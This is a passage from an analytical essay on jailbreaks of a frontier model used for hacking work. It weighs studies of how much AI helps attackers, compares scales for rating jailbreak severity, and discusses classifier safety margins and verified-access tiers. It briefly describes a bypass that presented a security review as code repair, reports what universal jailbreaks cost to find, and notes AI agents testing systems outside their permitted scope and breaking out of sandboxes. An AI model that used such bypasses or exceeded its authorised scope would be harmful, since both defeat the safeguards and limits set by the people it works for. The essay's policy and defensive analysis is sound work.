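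This test involved no novices using the agents, and the targets were practice systems that nobody was defending. Even so, it suggests that AI's overall uplift for a novice on these tasks went from small to very large within a year. A new jailbreak, however, adds almost nothing to the chance of success on tasks this easy, because a novice who can already solve all the challenges with a public agent cannot solve more of them with a jailbroken model.

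Experienced testers benefit as well. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing (authorised hacking to find an organisation's weaknesses). One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Each participant had eight hours to break into an identical test network. The researchers also ran the same agent once on its own.

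| | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings (average per person) | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Share with findings on the internal network | 15% | 65% | none |
| Share who tested systems outside the permitted scope | 10% | 75% | it did so 73 times |

The agent working alone produced the most findings but got the least far into the network. It worked on one outward-facing application, while the people who got further with AI redirected it when it stalled. An analyst who measured uplift by counting findings would have misjudged which arrangement was more dangerous to the network's owner. The gains from AI were also uneven, since the highest individual score went to someone working without it.

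People with AI made 104 distinct findings and people without it made 62, but only 46 were common to both. Of the 16 that only the unaided group made, experts rated 11 high or critical. In this experiment, an analyst who knew only how many flaws each group found could have inferred little about which flaws each could find. The worked example has the same problem with overlap.

Experts rejected 25.5% of the AI group's 411 candidate findings and about 19% of the other group's 139, a modest difference. Some of the rejected findings were unsupported, and others repeated something the person had already reported. Yu and colleagues chose the DeepSeek model partly because it would not often refuse to help with authorised tests. An attacker could presumably get much of the same help without a jailbreak, so that help belongs in the baseline.

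It is unclear whether novices or experts gain more from AI help. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria et al., 2026) studied reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code. In the study, 24 novices and 24 experts each worked on two challenges, one with AI help. AI raised the novices' rate of understanding by about 98%, to the experts' level. The experts gained little, and the AI's false statements sometimes misled them, especially when they were looking for vulnerabilities.

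A hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box suggests the opposite. It compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, over 36 challenges. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less-skilled ones did worse. Hack The Box reports that, among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 73.3% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 46% of those without. But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, and keen, skilled teams may have been more likely to use it.

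Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. A model that explains code helps people who cannot read it themselves, while an agent working through a hard challenge needs a user who can tell when it has gone wrong. The estimates by Murray and colleagues show no consistent pattern by skill either. An analyst who judges a jailbreak only by how much it helps novices may therefore overlook the people it helps most.

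Defenders gain from AI too. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found, in a trial with 58 people, that those working with a language model raised fewer false alarms when looking for phishing emails and missed fewer attacks when looking for intrusions. None of the trials of attackers' tasks subtracts this benefit from the attackers' gains.

Real cases show that novices use these tools, but such cases have no control group. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that one beginner breached 14 companies while AI agents did most of the work. We don't know what that person could have done with older tools, so we can't tell how much of the damage was due to uplift.

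### Objections to using other models as the baseline

Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by showing that other models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had got from it. Critics can object to this kind of defence on several grounds.

**Equal performance on known flaws doesn't show equal ability on unknown ones.** Two models may both find an easy flaw while only one can find a flaw that experts have missed for years. ITPro's *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* reports that in 2024, GPT-4 could exploit a flaw reliably only when given its public description, and succeeded just 7% of the time without one. More recently, PentesterLab (2026) reports that Eddie Zhang tried several AI-assisted approaches on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. A widely used code scanner and an autonomous AI agent that ran for almost 12 hours both missed it.

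Public models can, however, find new flaws. Forescout used them with an agent framework and its own additions to discover four zero-days in OpenNDS, including one its analysts had missed in an earlier review. The gap between a jailbroken model and the alternatives on unknown flaws may therefore be small, but only a test on unpublished flaws can show whether it is.

**"Others can do it" leaves out speed and volume.** A list of models that can find a flaw doesn't show how long each one takes or how much it costs. This matters because attackers often have more targets than they can handle. Sanabria (2026) recalls in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* that the two criminals behind the 2016 Uber breach had collected over 100,000 working logins to private code stores. When the police caught them, they had used only one besides Uber's. According to heise online's *AI and Security*, the security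 researcher Sean Heelan argues that AI removes this limit, so a group's capacity to attack will depend on how much it spends on AI rather than how many hackers it employs.

Evaluators should measure findings or exploits per hour and per dollar for both the jailbroken model and the baseline. The comparison may favour either one. A leading model can be faster than its rivals, but it can also cost more, as Opus 4.6 did when AISI compared it with the open-weight GLM-5.2. A jailbreak is also hard to scale if a person must guide every step, as apparently happened for part of the work in Amazon's report. Neither Anthropic nor the government published figures on speed or cost.

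**Each developer can excuse its own jailbreak by pointing to the others.** Suppose attackers can jailbreak any of ten companies' models into finding the viewer's picture flaw. If one company fixes its model, attackers can still use the other nine, so each company can truthfully say that its own jailbreak adds nothing. Yet if all ten fixed their models, attackers might never get a description of the flaw. Judging each jailbreak only by its marginal uplift would give no company a reason to fix its model.

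This is a strong objection to using marginal uplift as a standard for the whole industry, but it doesn't make the measure useless. A company deciding whether to withdraw its model needs to know what the withdrawal would achieve, given what its rivals are doing now. A regulator writing a rule for all ten companies should ask how much their models together add to what attackers would have if every company complied. That baseline would still include public scanners, published exploits and open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies. Anthropic's list included a model from the open-weight Kimi series, so its argument about the flaws in Amazon's report would hold even under this stricter comparison.

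**The baseline may itself rest on poorly guarded models.** In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It ran the same automated attacks on each model and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For hacking, the estimate was $24 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

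These prices are for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own toolkit, and an expert could probably do better. The Fable 5 result also dates from after the model returned with a new classifier, so it doesn't show how well the June version would have resisted attack.

FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will try others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest model available. If the baseline includes Grok 4.5 with its safeguards broken, the weaker those safeguards are, the less a jailbreak of Fable 5 appears to matter. If Grok's developer repaired them, the uplift from the Fable jailbreak could rise suddenly without any change to Fable.

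That makes the rating less stable, but it describes the attacker's position correctly. A more serious problem is that a cheap jailbreak is a substitute only if the model it unlocks is capable enough. In ExploitGym, Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited far fewer flaws than Mythos Preview. Unlocking Gemini for $300 would be a fair replacement for a jailbreak that yields simple findings, but a very poor one for a jailbreak that unlocked everything Fable 5 could do.

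## Scales for rating the severity of a jailbreak

Marginal uplift measures how much a jailbreak helps an attacker who uses it. A company or government deciding how quickly to react also needs to know how many people can obtain the jailbreak, how hard it is to use and how many kinds of attack it helps with. No agreed scale combined these factors when Amazon reported its findings on Fable 5 in June 2026. By mid-November, Anthropic, CNAS and the Frontier Model Forum had each proposed a way to combine them.

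### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic outlined its scale on 30 June and published a fuller draft in early July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels. The lowest, CJS-0, is merely "Informational", and levels 1 to 4 are Low, Medium, High and Critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on scores for four things:

- *Capability gain*, or uplift, is how far one successful use of the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond scanners, public exploit collections, other companies' models and anything else already available. The top score, 4, is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
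- *Breadth* is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponization* is the effort and skill needed to get from knowing the technique to a working attack. The score is higher when the model does more of the work.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public technique gets full marks, as does one so easy to find that it might as well be public. A technique scores 0 if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a middle step for techniques that testers can find with standard effort.

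The evaluator scores capability gain first. If that score is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous it is. Otherwise the evaluator adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. Reviewers may then raise the level if they think it understates the risk, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: the jailbreak produces a single output that is alarming in itself, nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or it becomes much worse when combined with other known jailbreaks.

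Mitchell reports examples from Anthropic for both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack, of the kind found in common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

Adding the scores may look crude, since the factors behind expected harm multiply, as they do in Murray and colleagues' model. But Anthropic calls its levels "logarithmic in spirit", and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities. Suppose each point on any of the four axes multiplies expected harm by a fixed factor *k*. A jailbreak with scores *g*, *b*, *w* and *d* then has expected harm proportional to

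*k*^*g* × *k*^*b* × *k*^*w* × *k*^*d* = *k*^(*g* + *b* + *w* + *d*).

This is also why zero capability gain needs its own rule. A score of 0 in the formula multiplies harm by 1, not by 0. Without the rule, a famous, easy and broad jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new would still get a high total.

### Where the distance to an exploit enters

None of the four scores directly records whether the model produced a description, a triggering input or a working exploit. Capability gain comes closest, but it compares the output with what the attacker could get elsewhere, so a description of a flaw that nobody else can find may score higher than a publicly available working exploit.

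The distance between a vulnerability description and a working exploit might also affect ease of weaponization, depending on how an evaluator reads the draft. Anthropic explains that capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. Suppose a one-sentence jailbreak gets a model to describe flaws in any program but never to exploit them. Pasting in the sentence takes no skill with language models, so by Anthropic's explanation the jailbreak should score high for ease. But the draft also defines ease as the effort needed to reach "a working attack". If that effort includes the weeks an expert might spend turning a description into an exploit, the same jailbreak should score low.

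The first reading better fits the June outline, where Anthropic contrasted jailbreaks that need skilled prompting and many retries with those that work on the first or second try. Evaluators could also agree on a score more easily under this reading, because they can count prompts and retries. Under the second, they would have to decide whether the attacker is a beginner, an exploit developer or someone with a second model that writes exploits. But under the first reading, only capability gain can reflect the gap between a vulnerability description and a working exploit, and the draft doesn't explain how many points to take off for a description that its finder can't use.

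### The CNAS and Frontier Model Forum proposals

CNAS proposed four axes of its own on 26 June, four days before Anthropic's outline:

- *universality*, whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields;
- *depth*, whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent;
- *unlocks*, how dangerous the resulting content is, from minor or already available material to help with grave harm that attackers could not cause without it;
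- *diffusion*, how widely the jailbreak can spread, from one expert team to anyone who reads a published prompt.

Universality, unlocks and diffusion roughly match breadth, capability gain and discoverability in Anthropic's draft. Depth has no counterpart there, and it is the more useful addition for judging how close a jailbreak brings an attacker to a working exploit. Mythos Preview needed more than 100 turns to reach code execution when it exploited flaws in V8. A jailbreak that fails after one exchange might still produce a good vulnerability description, but it could hardly keep a model complying for that many turns. Depth is an incomplete measure, though, because an attacker can take the description to another model and continue there.

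CNAS does not assign numbers or explain how to combine the axes, but it gives more detail on who should do the rating and what should follow. CAISI and the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, would receive each report, reproduce the jailbreak and its variants, and test it on other developers' models. The government's response would depend on the severity, ranging from having the developer patch the jailbreak to limiting access to verified users or cutting off public access. Officials could also help the likely victims strengthen their defences.

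In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists its criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These closely resemble Anthropic's criteria of capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization. The Forum's members are AI developers, so its scale is more likely than Anthropic's to become common practice. Both scales are equally open to the objection that companies would be rating their own products.

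### How the scales differ from CVSS

CVSS scores a software flaw from 0 to 10. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), from FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, describes four groups of measurements. The Base group covers qualities of the flaw that stay the same over time and across users. The Threat group covers what changes over time, the Environmental group covers what is specific to one user's systems, and the Supplemental group holds further information.

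CVSS accounts for how close a vulnerability is to a working exploit through exploit maturity, a measure in its Threat group that CERT/CC traces through successive versions. According to the unofficial *Quick Reference Cheatsheet*, an analyst who knows of no exploit can lower the score, and one who finds only a public proof of concept can lower it by less. Anthropic's draft has no such measure. It also has no score for whether attackers are already using a jailbreak, although Anthropic gives active use against power grids or banks as an example of what would put a jailbreak in the most severe class.

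FIRST also specifies that CVSS scores use worst-case values when an analyst has not filled in the Threat and Environmental metrics. Anthropic's draft has no similar rule for capability gain, so if nobody has tested a jailbreak on harder targets, the evaluator can treat the lack of evidence as a sign of either danger or safety.

The two scales can give opposite results because CVSS measures the danger to a server that still has the flaw, while CJS measures how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* reports that Log4Shell has a CVSS score of 10, but a jailbreak that led a model to find it today would be CJS-0.

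People might misuse a jailbreak scale as they have misused CVSS. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes how US federal agencies for years set repair deadlines mainly by Base scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected machine. It cites research finding that fixing flaws by CVSS severity alone reduces risk no better than choosing them at random. CISA has since replaced the policy with the decision scheme that includes CERT/CC's *Exploitation*. Security teams can also consult the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. Nobody could yet build a similar forecast for jailbreaks, because there is no comparable record of what attackers do with a jailbroken model's output.

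Resilient Cyber also objects that Anthropic's criteria leave out where the model is running. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that can change a company's live systems. The omission is serious for firms that deploy such agents, but it matters less for the misuse in Amazon's report, where the attacker would be the model's user and would supply the target.

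### Thresholds for models

Before AI developers proposed scales for rating jailbreaks, they rated the cyber risk of models. In 2023, the research organisation METR introduced the idea of company policies for managing the risks of their most advanced systems. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the policies set capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs closer assessment or stronger safeguards if it could enable serious harm without them.

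A capability threshold is based on what a model could do without safeguards, while a jailbreak scale rates how much of that ability someone got past them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so they fall on the same side of any capability threshold. A company can use that result to decide that Fable 5 needs strong protection, but not to determine whether a particular jailbreak of Fable 5 exposed a tenth of the model's hacking ability or all of it.

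The two ratings were easy to confuse in June. Sacks rated the model behind the safeguards, while Anthropic rated what the jailbreak had produced. A threshold gives a rough upper limit on the harm a complete jailbreak could do, but only evidence about the particular jailbreak can show how close it came to that limit.

The thresholds use vague terms such as "significant" uplift, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the policies sometimes also lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. Most thresholds concern help to low-skilled attackers, while Anthropic's draft scale gives particular weight to help that experts would find useful. A jailbreak that lets a model find difficult flaws but not write exploits could leave novices no better off and still score 4 for capability gain.

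### Scoring the Fable 5 report

Two cases show how Anthropic's rules work. Suppose that each axis runs from 0 to 4 and that totals of 1–4 count as Low, 5–8 as Medium, 9–12 as High and 13–16 as Critical. These ranges are invented for the example, as are the scores, except where Anthropic's rules fix them.

The first step may be enough to decide the Fable 5 jailbreak's rating. If an evaluator accepts that Anthropic's tests on other models fully settle the question of capability gain, the gain is 0 and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, despite the one demonstration of exploitation.

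But the tests covered only the output in Amazon's report. An evaluator who thinks the technique might have revealed harder flaws in other programs could give it 1 for capability gain, and the remaining scores would then count. The technique worked on several flaws but only for one kind of task, so breadth might be 1 or 2. Ease of weaponization might also be 1 or 2, because Amazon's researchers had to carry out several steps by hand.

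Discoverability is harder to score. Amazon reported the technique privately, which earns a 0 under Anthropic's rule about trusted reporters. But the technique consisted largely of presenting a security review as code repair, and an evaluator might consider that obvious enough to treat as public, which earns the maximum of 4. The draft doesn't explain which rule takes priority. The total could therefore be anywhere from 3 (1 + 1 + 1 + 0), rated Low, to 9 (1 + 2 + 2 + 4), rated High.

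Evaluators who agree on all the published facts could give the same jailbreak any level from CJS-0 to CJS-3. The largest jump occurs when capability gain changes from 0 to 1, because all the other scores then begin to count. For a jailbreak like this one, whose output was modest and whose limits nobody has tested, the scale mostly expresses the original disagreement in numbers.

CNAS's axes give a milder range of severity ratings. On the published evidence, the jailbreak would rate low on unlocks, and it would also rate low on diffusion if only Amazon's team had the method. Its ratings on universality and depth are uncertain, but CNAS would have government testers try variants of the jailbreak before rating it, which might supply some of the missing evidence.

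Jailbreak ratings would benefit from a practice used in automated penetration testing. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes capping a flaw's CVSS score according to what the tester has demonstrated. The cap is 6.9 if the tester only reached the flaw, 8.9 if they read data, 9.4 if they changed data, and 10 if they ran code on the target or went further. A separate "potential" score records the worst that might be possible. In the case of the Fable 5 report, Anthropic and the White House were each, in effect, defending one of these two scores. The report would get a low demonstrated score and a potential score that stays high until someone tests the technique on difficult, unpublished flaws.

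### Scoring a single grave flaw

Suppose a researcher spends months finding a jailbreak that works only once. It gets a model to describe an unknown flaw in the document viewer that would let an attacker take over any computer that opens a malicious file. No other tool or model can find the flaw. The model does not write an exploit, and the researcher tells only the model's developer.

Capability gain is 4 because the output would be valuable even to experts and the consequences could be severe. Breadth is 0 because the technique works on a single vulnerability. Discoverability is 0 because finding the technique took months and the researcher kept it confidential. Ease of weaponization might be 4 if the scale covers only the prompting, or 1 if it also covers writing the exploit.

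| | Fable 5 report, if capability gain is 1 | Single grave flaw in the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | 1–2 | 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1–2 | 1–4 |
| Discoverability | 0–4 | 0 |
| Total | 3–9 | 5–8 |
| Provisional level | Low to High | Medium |

A jailbreak that exposes every user of a popular program is only Medium under these assumptions, and it could rank below the one in Amazon's report. Critics of adding up the axis scores would cite this as a case where low scores on the other axes mask a very high score on one.

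Treating the points as logarithms answers part of the objection. Other things equal, a technique that works on one flaw and is known to one person is less dangerous than one that works on a hundred flaws and is known to everyone. But Anthropic's breadth score counts flaws and tasks rather than victims. IBM puts the share of digital assets vulnerable to Log4Shell at an estimated 10%, yet a jailbreak that found only Log4Shell would have scored 0 for breadth even in 2021.

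Anthropic anticipated this problem by listing a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable. Reviewers could therefore raise this case from Medium to High or Critical. That is the right outcome, but it depends on their judgement rather than the sum, and the draft doesn't specify how far they should raise the level. They can also consider the distance to an exploit here, and may reasonably worry less if the viewer's mitigations make the flaw very hard to use.

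The sum can also overrate a jailbreak. A well-known trick that works everywhere but adds only slightly to what attackers can do would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, which is Critical, and reviewers could not lower it. The rule against lowering makes sense as a defence against companies playing down their own jailbreaks. Publishing the four scores alongside the level would protect better against both errors, because readers could see that one jailbreak was Critical because it was well known and another was Medium despite scoring 4 for capability gain.

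The viewer case would rate lowest on CNAS's scale for universality and diffusion and highest for unlocks. CNAS does not combine these ratings arithmetically, so officials would have to decide which matters most. CNAS's advice on how to respond is more helpful. Blocking the jailbreak would not remove the flaw in the viewer, so the most urgent step is to tell the viewer's maker and get a patch to its users.

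### Companies as judges of their own models

Developers benefit from low severity ratings. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave and his co-authors write that developers listen to reports but contest the severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave writes from experience as head of FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Anthropic now takes reports of cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, but reviews them itself.

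The rule against lowering a level limits a company's discretion at the end of the process, after the company has made most of the important choices. A company that wants a low rating only needs to argue that capability gain is zero, and it chooses which rival models to test, how hard to push them and what counts as the same output. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 depended on such choices.

Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software suppliers running their own vulnerability scoring systems. It favors moving the work to a body with wider membership, and suggests the AI Vulnerability Scoring System project at OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, which also includes representatives of Anthropic and AWS. Moving the work there would involve more outsiders without excluding the companies.

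CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency assign the rating, which would remove the commercial interest. It would not have removed all suspicion in June, when the administration was in open conflict with Anthropic. Government testers' work can also be hard to check. Kessler, for example, cited an evaluation without disclosing its findings.

Who supplies the evidence for capability gain matters more than who owns the scale. A developer's conflict of interest would do much less harm if the developer had to give its test materials to an outside evaluator who could publish a different score. Some of the material would have to stay confidential, since a jailbreak or a list of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but the number of attempts and the choice of comparison models could usually be disclosed.

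### Ratings that go out of date

A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what attackers can already do without it, which changes as other developers release models. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 30 September 2026) reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, and found both these abilities and weak safeguards. Once attackers can download a model this capable, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocks similar abilities adds much less to what they can do, and its CJS level should fall even if Anthropic has not fixed it.

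Anthropic's rule against lowering a level need not prevent a later assessment from giving a lower score. The rule stops reviewers from marking down a score they think is too high, whereas the later assessment would calculate a new score from a new baseline, as Anthropic does in its Log4Shell example. CVSS separates stable Base metrics from Threat metrics, which change over time. A jailbreak scale could likewise record breadth and the model's actual output once, and record capability gain with a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

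The release of a model like GLM-5.3 can also raise a jailbreak's severity score, if the new model misses flaws that a jailbroken Fable 5 finds but can exploit them once it has a description. An evaluator who updates the score therefore has to test whether the new model finds the same flaws unaided and whether it can exploit the ones it missed when given descriptions of them.

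## Where safeguards separate finding flaws from exploiting them

A severity rating matters once someone gets past a safeguard. The developer first has to decide what the safeguard should stop. For hacking, that means choosing a point between a vulnerability description and a working exploit. Anthropic published its choice for Claude Fable 5 in early July 2026, in the post that set out its draft severity scale.

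### Four categories of use

Anthropic trains Fable 5's safety classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block for now |
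| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing simple or already identified flaws, debugging, installing patches | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk activities are routine for people companies pay to test their systems, but intruders take the same steps without permission. Anthropic therefore blocks these activities for all Fable 5 users until it has better ways to limit them to people it can trust.

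Exploit development counts as high-risk however simple the exploit is. Finding flaws can fall into either dual-use category, depending on what other models can do. This rule applies the argument from availability, that if many public models can find a flaw, stopping Fable 5 from finding it takes a tool away from defenders and protects almost nobody. Anthropic also cites the long-held view among security professionals and the US government that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly does more good than harm. But that view assumes that the finder tells the software's maintainers, which an attacker won't do. It therefore supports allowing these requests only if enough of the people making them are defenders.

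The rule is also hard to apply. A person who asks a model to look for flaws in a file may use the same words whether the file contains an obvious mistake or a flaw that experts have missed for ten years. The difference appears only in the model's answer, and even then someone would have to run other models on the file to learn whether they miss the flaw. Anthropic's post doesn't explain how a classifier could tell the two cases apart.

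Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, according to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm found that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found were missed by every other leading model it tested. At least one rival found each of the remaining bugs, so those might be low-risk under the July rule. The firm could tell the two groups apart only because it had run all the models.

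### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes making safeguards both strong and precise enough as a major challenge. A strong classifier misses few dangerous requests, and a precise one blocks few harmless ones. Until a developer can build a better classifier, it has to trade one quality for the other.

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous. It calls these requests the safety margin. Earlier models had a safety margin too, but Fable 5's was much wider.

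A wide margin blocks many harmless requests because harmless requests are common. In a made-up example, users make 100,000 requests about code, and 100 of them are dangerous. At its normal setting, a classifier blocks 95 of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones, or 999. At a stricter setting, it blocks 99 of the dangerous requests and 3% of the harmless ones, or 2,997. The stricter setting therefore blocks four more dangerous requests and 1,998 more harmless ones.

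Anthropic argues that a jailbreak may do little harm if it gets a request in the margin past the classifier, because Anthropic would have preferred to allow that work. The same jailbreak may not work for dangerous requests, which lie further from the boundary. Anthropic calls such a bypass minor, as distinct from a universal jailbreak or a narrow harmful one, which unlocks a single dangerous behaviour. On 30 June, it considered every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then to be minor.

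The explanation is plausible, but it assumes that a bypass works less well on more dangerous requests. If a bypass made the classifier misread dangerous requests as readily as borderline ones, a wider margin would give no protection. Testing a bypass on dangerous requests is the only way to tell which kind it is.

Anthropic's July list also seems to conflict with its account of Amazon's report. The list classes exploit development as high-risk, and in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Yet Anthropic wrote that the technique "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work". The list and the account can both be right if the code was closer to an input that triggers the flaw than to a working exploit. Otherwise, Anthropic must be treating an exploit as harmless if any model can write it. Its list makes that exception for finding flaws but not for exploiting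 them.

### The new classifier and its cost

The classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure is for one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a different one. AWS says its testers worked on the improved protections.

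Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Katie Moussouris replied in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. She argued that the change would slow defenders while attackers kept using open-weight and foreign models.

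When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the flaws in Amazon's report, so a blocked user may still learn about them unless Opus's own safeguards also block the request. The block mainly withholds capabilities that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks. This makes sense if the aim is to deny attackers anything new, but defenders with harmless requests lose those capabilities too.

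### Where the line should go

Amy Herzog of AWS took the strictest view on finding flaws. She said the guardrails' most important objective is to keep adversaries from doing deep vulnerability research, partly so that companies, governments and universities have a chance to protect their systems before adversaries get the new abilities. On this view, an unknown flaw is the scarce part of an attack, because no patch exists for it and an attacker may be able to get the exploit written elsewhere.

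Recent results support the idea that hard flaws are scarce. Pogorelec describes a test in which Anthropic had its models look for 1,829 publicly known flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5, running without safeguards, found 81.3%. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that each round of work on Firefox had left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures.

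Safeguards could instead block exploit writing. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) shows the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refusing to write an exploit for a flaw that is already public, and offering to help find vulnerable versions and detect attacks instead. Guarding this step makes most sense against attackers who can't write exploits themselves. It also fits Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz results, in which skill at finding flaws did not predict skill at exploiting them.

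Moussouris objects to separating the stages when doing so gets in defenders' way. She regards finding a bug, fixing it and checking the fix as one job, and she argues that the danger comes from the bugs rather than the models' abilities. She wants to remove only the guardrails most likely to stop defenders and drive up computing costs.

Three requests about the document viewer from earlier show where these views part.

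A developer might paste in the picture routine and ask the model to repair it. Someone who mainly wants to stop exploit writing can allow this, but someone who wants to stop deep vulnerability research has a reason to refuse if the routine contains a subtle, unknown flaw, because the repaired code shows where the flaw was. Refusing, however, would leave in place the kind of flaw that most needs fixing. Anthropic classes fixing a simple or identified flaw as benign and finding a very difficult one as high-risk, so its categories don't settle this case. Moussouris's objection is strongest for this request.

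The developer next asks for a test proving that the patch works. A good test fails on the old version of the viewer and passes on the new one, so it usually has to include an input that triggers the flaw. Because the developer already knows about the flaw, a safeguard against deep vulnerability research would prevent little harm here. A safeguard against exploit writing would prevent more, because the test gives attackers a start against users who haven't updated. The test for the picture flaw may do no more than crash the viewer, but if the flaw is a website's hard-coded administrator password, a test that tries the old password is already a working attack. Safeguards should therefore be stricter about tests for simple flaws like the hard-coded password than about tests for memory flaws.

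The three views come closest to agreeing when the developer asks for a working exploit. Refusing still hinders some defenders, but they need exploits less often than repairs or tests, so Moussouris's argument gives much less reason to allow this request for everyone. Someone who mainly fears unknown flaws might worry less about an exploit for a patched flaw, although a clinic that never installs the patch would still be at risk.

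Blocking exploit writing is easier than blocking the search for flaws, since it depends less on how hard a flaw was to find. It is enough for a model that finds only flaws that public models can also find. But if a model finds flaws that no other can, attackers with their own exploit developers could still use it to find flaws, which is the help they most lack. Anthropic's decision to restrict both is reasonable for Fable 5, but the restriction on finding flaws causes much of the trouble for defenders.

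### How well filters stop exploit requests

ExploitGym directly tests whether safeguards can block exploit writing. GPT-5.5 produced its 120 exploits with OpenAI's external filters off. Wang and colleagues then restored the default filters and used the default instructions. The filters blocked every exploit attempt, 88.2% of them before the agent had used any tools. In the rest, the agent made an average of 4.4 valid requests to the model, but it was still surveying the target when the filters stopped it and had made no progress towards an exploit.

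GPT-5.4 refused only 36 tasks when the filters were off. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.4 is a different model, but it suggests that the external filters blocked far more tasks than the models' own training did.

Everyone in this test asked openly for an exploit, so the result shows how the filters handle an undisguised request but provides little evidence about jailbreaks. ExploitGym also contains no harmless tasks. A filter that blocked every question about software would have got the same perfect score, so the test can't show how much OpenAI's filters hinder ordinary developers.

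### Access for verified defenders

Since a penetration tester and a criminal can send identical requests, developers have begun to vary the rules according to who is asking.

OpenAI described three levels of access to GPT-5.5 in May 2026. The default version has standard safeguards. Defenders vetted by OpenAI can join Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes the filters for work such as identifying vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking patches. In OpenAI's example, the model at this level writes a demonstration exploit for a published flaw but declines to run it against a live system. A separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, does run it. It is for authorised testing by a smaller group under closer supervision, and OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse less rather than to be more capable.

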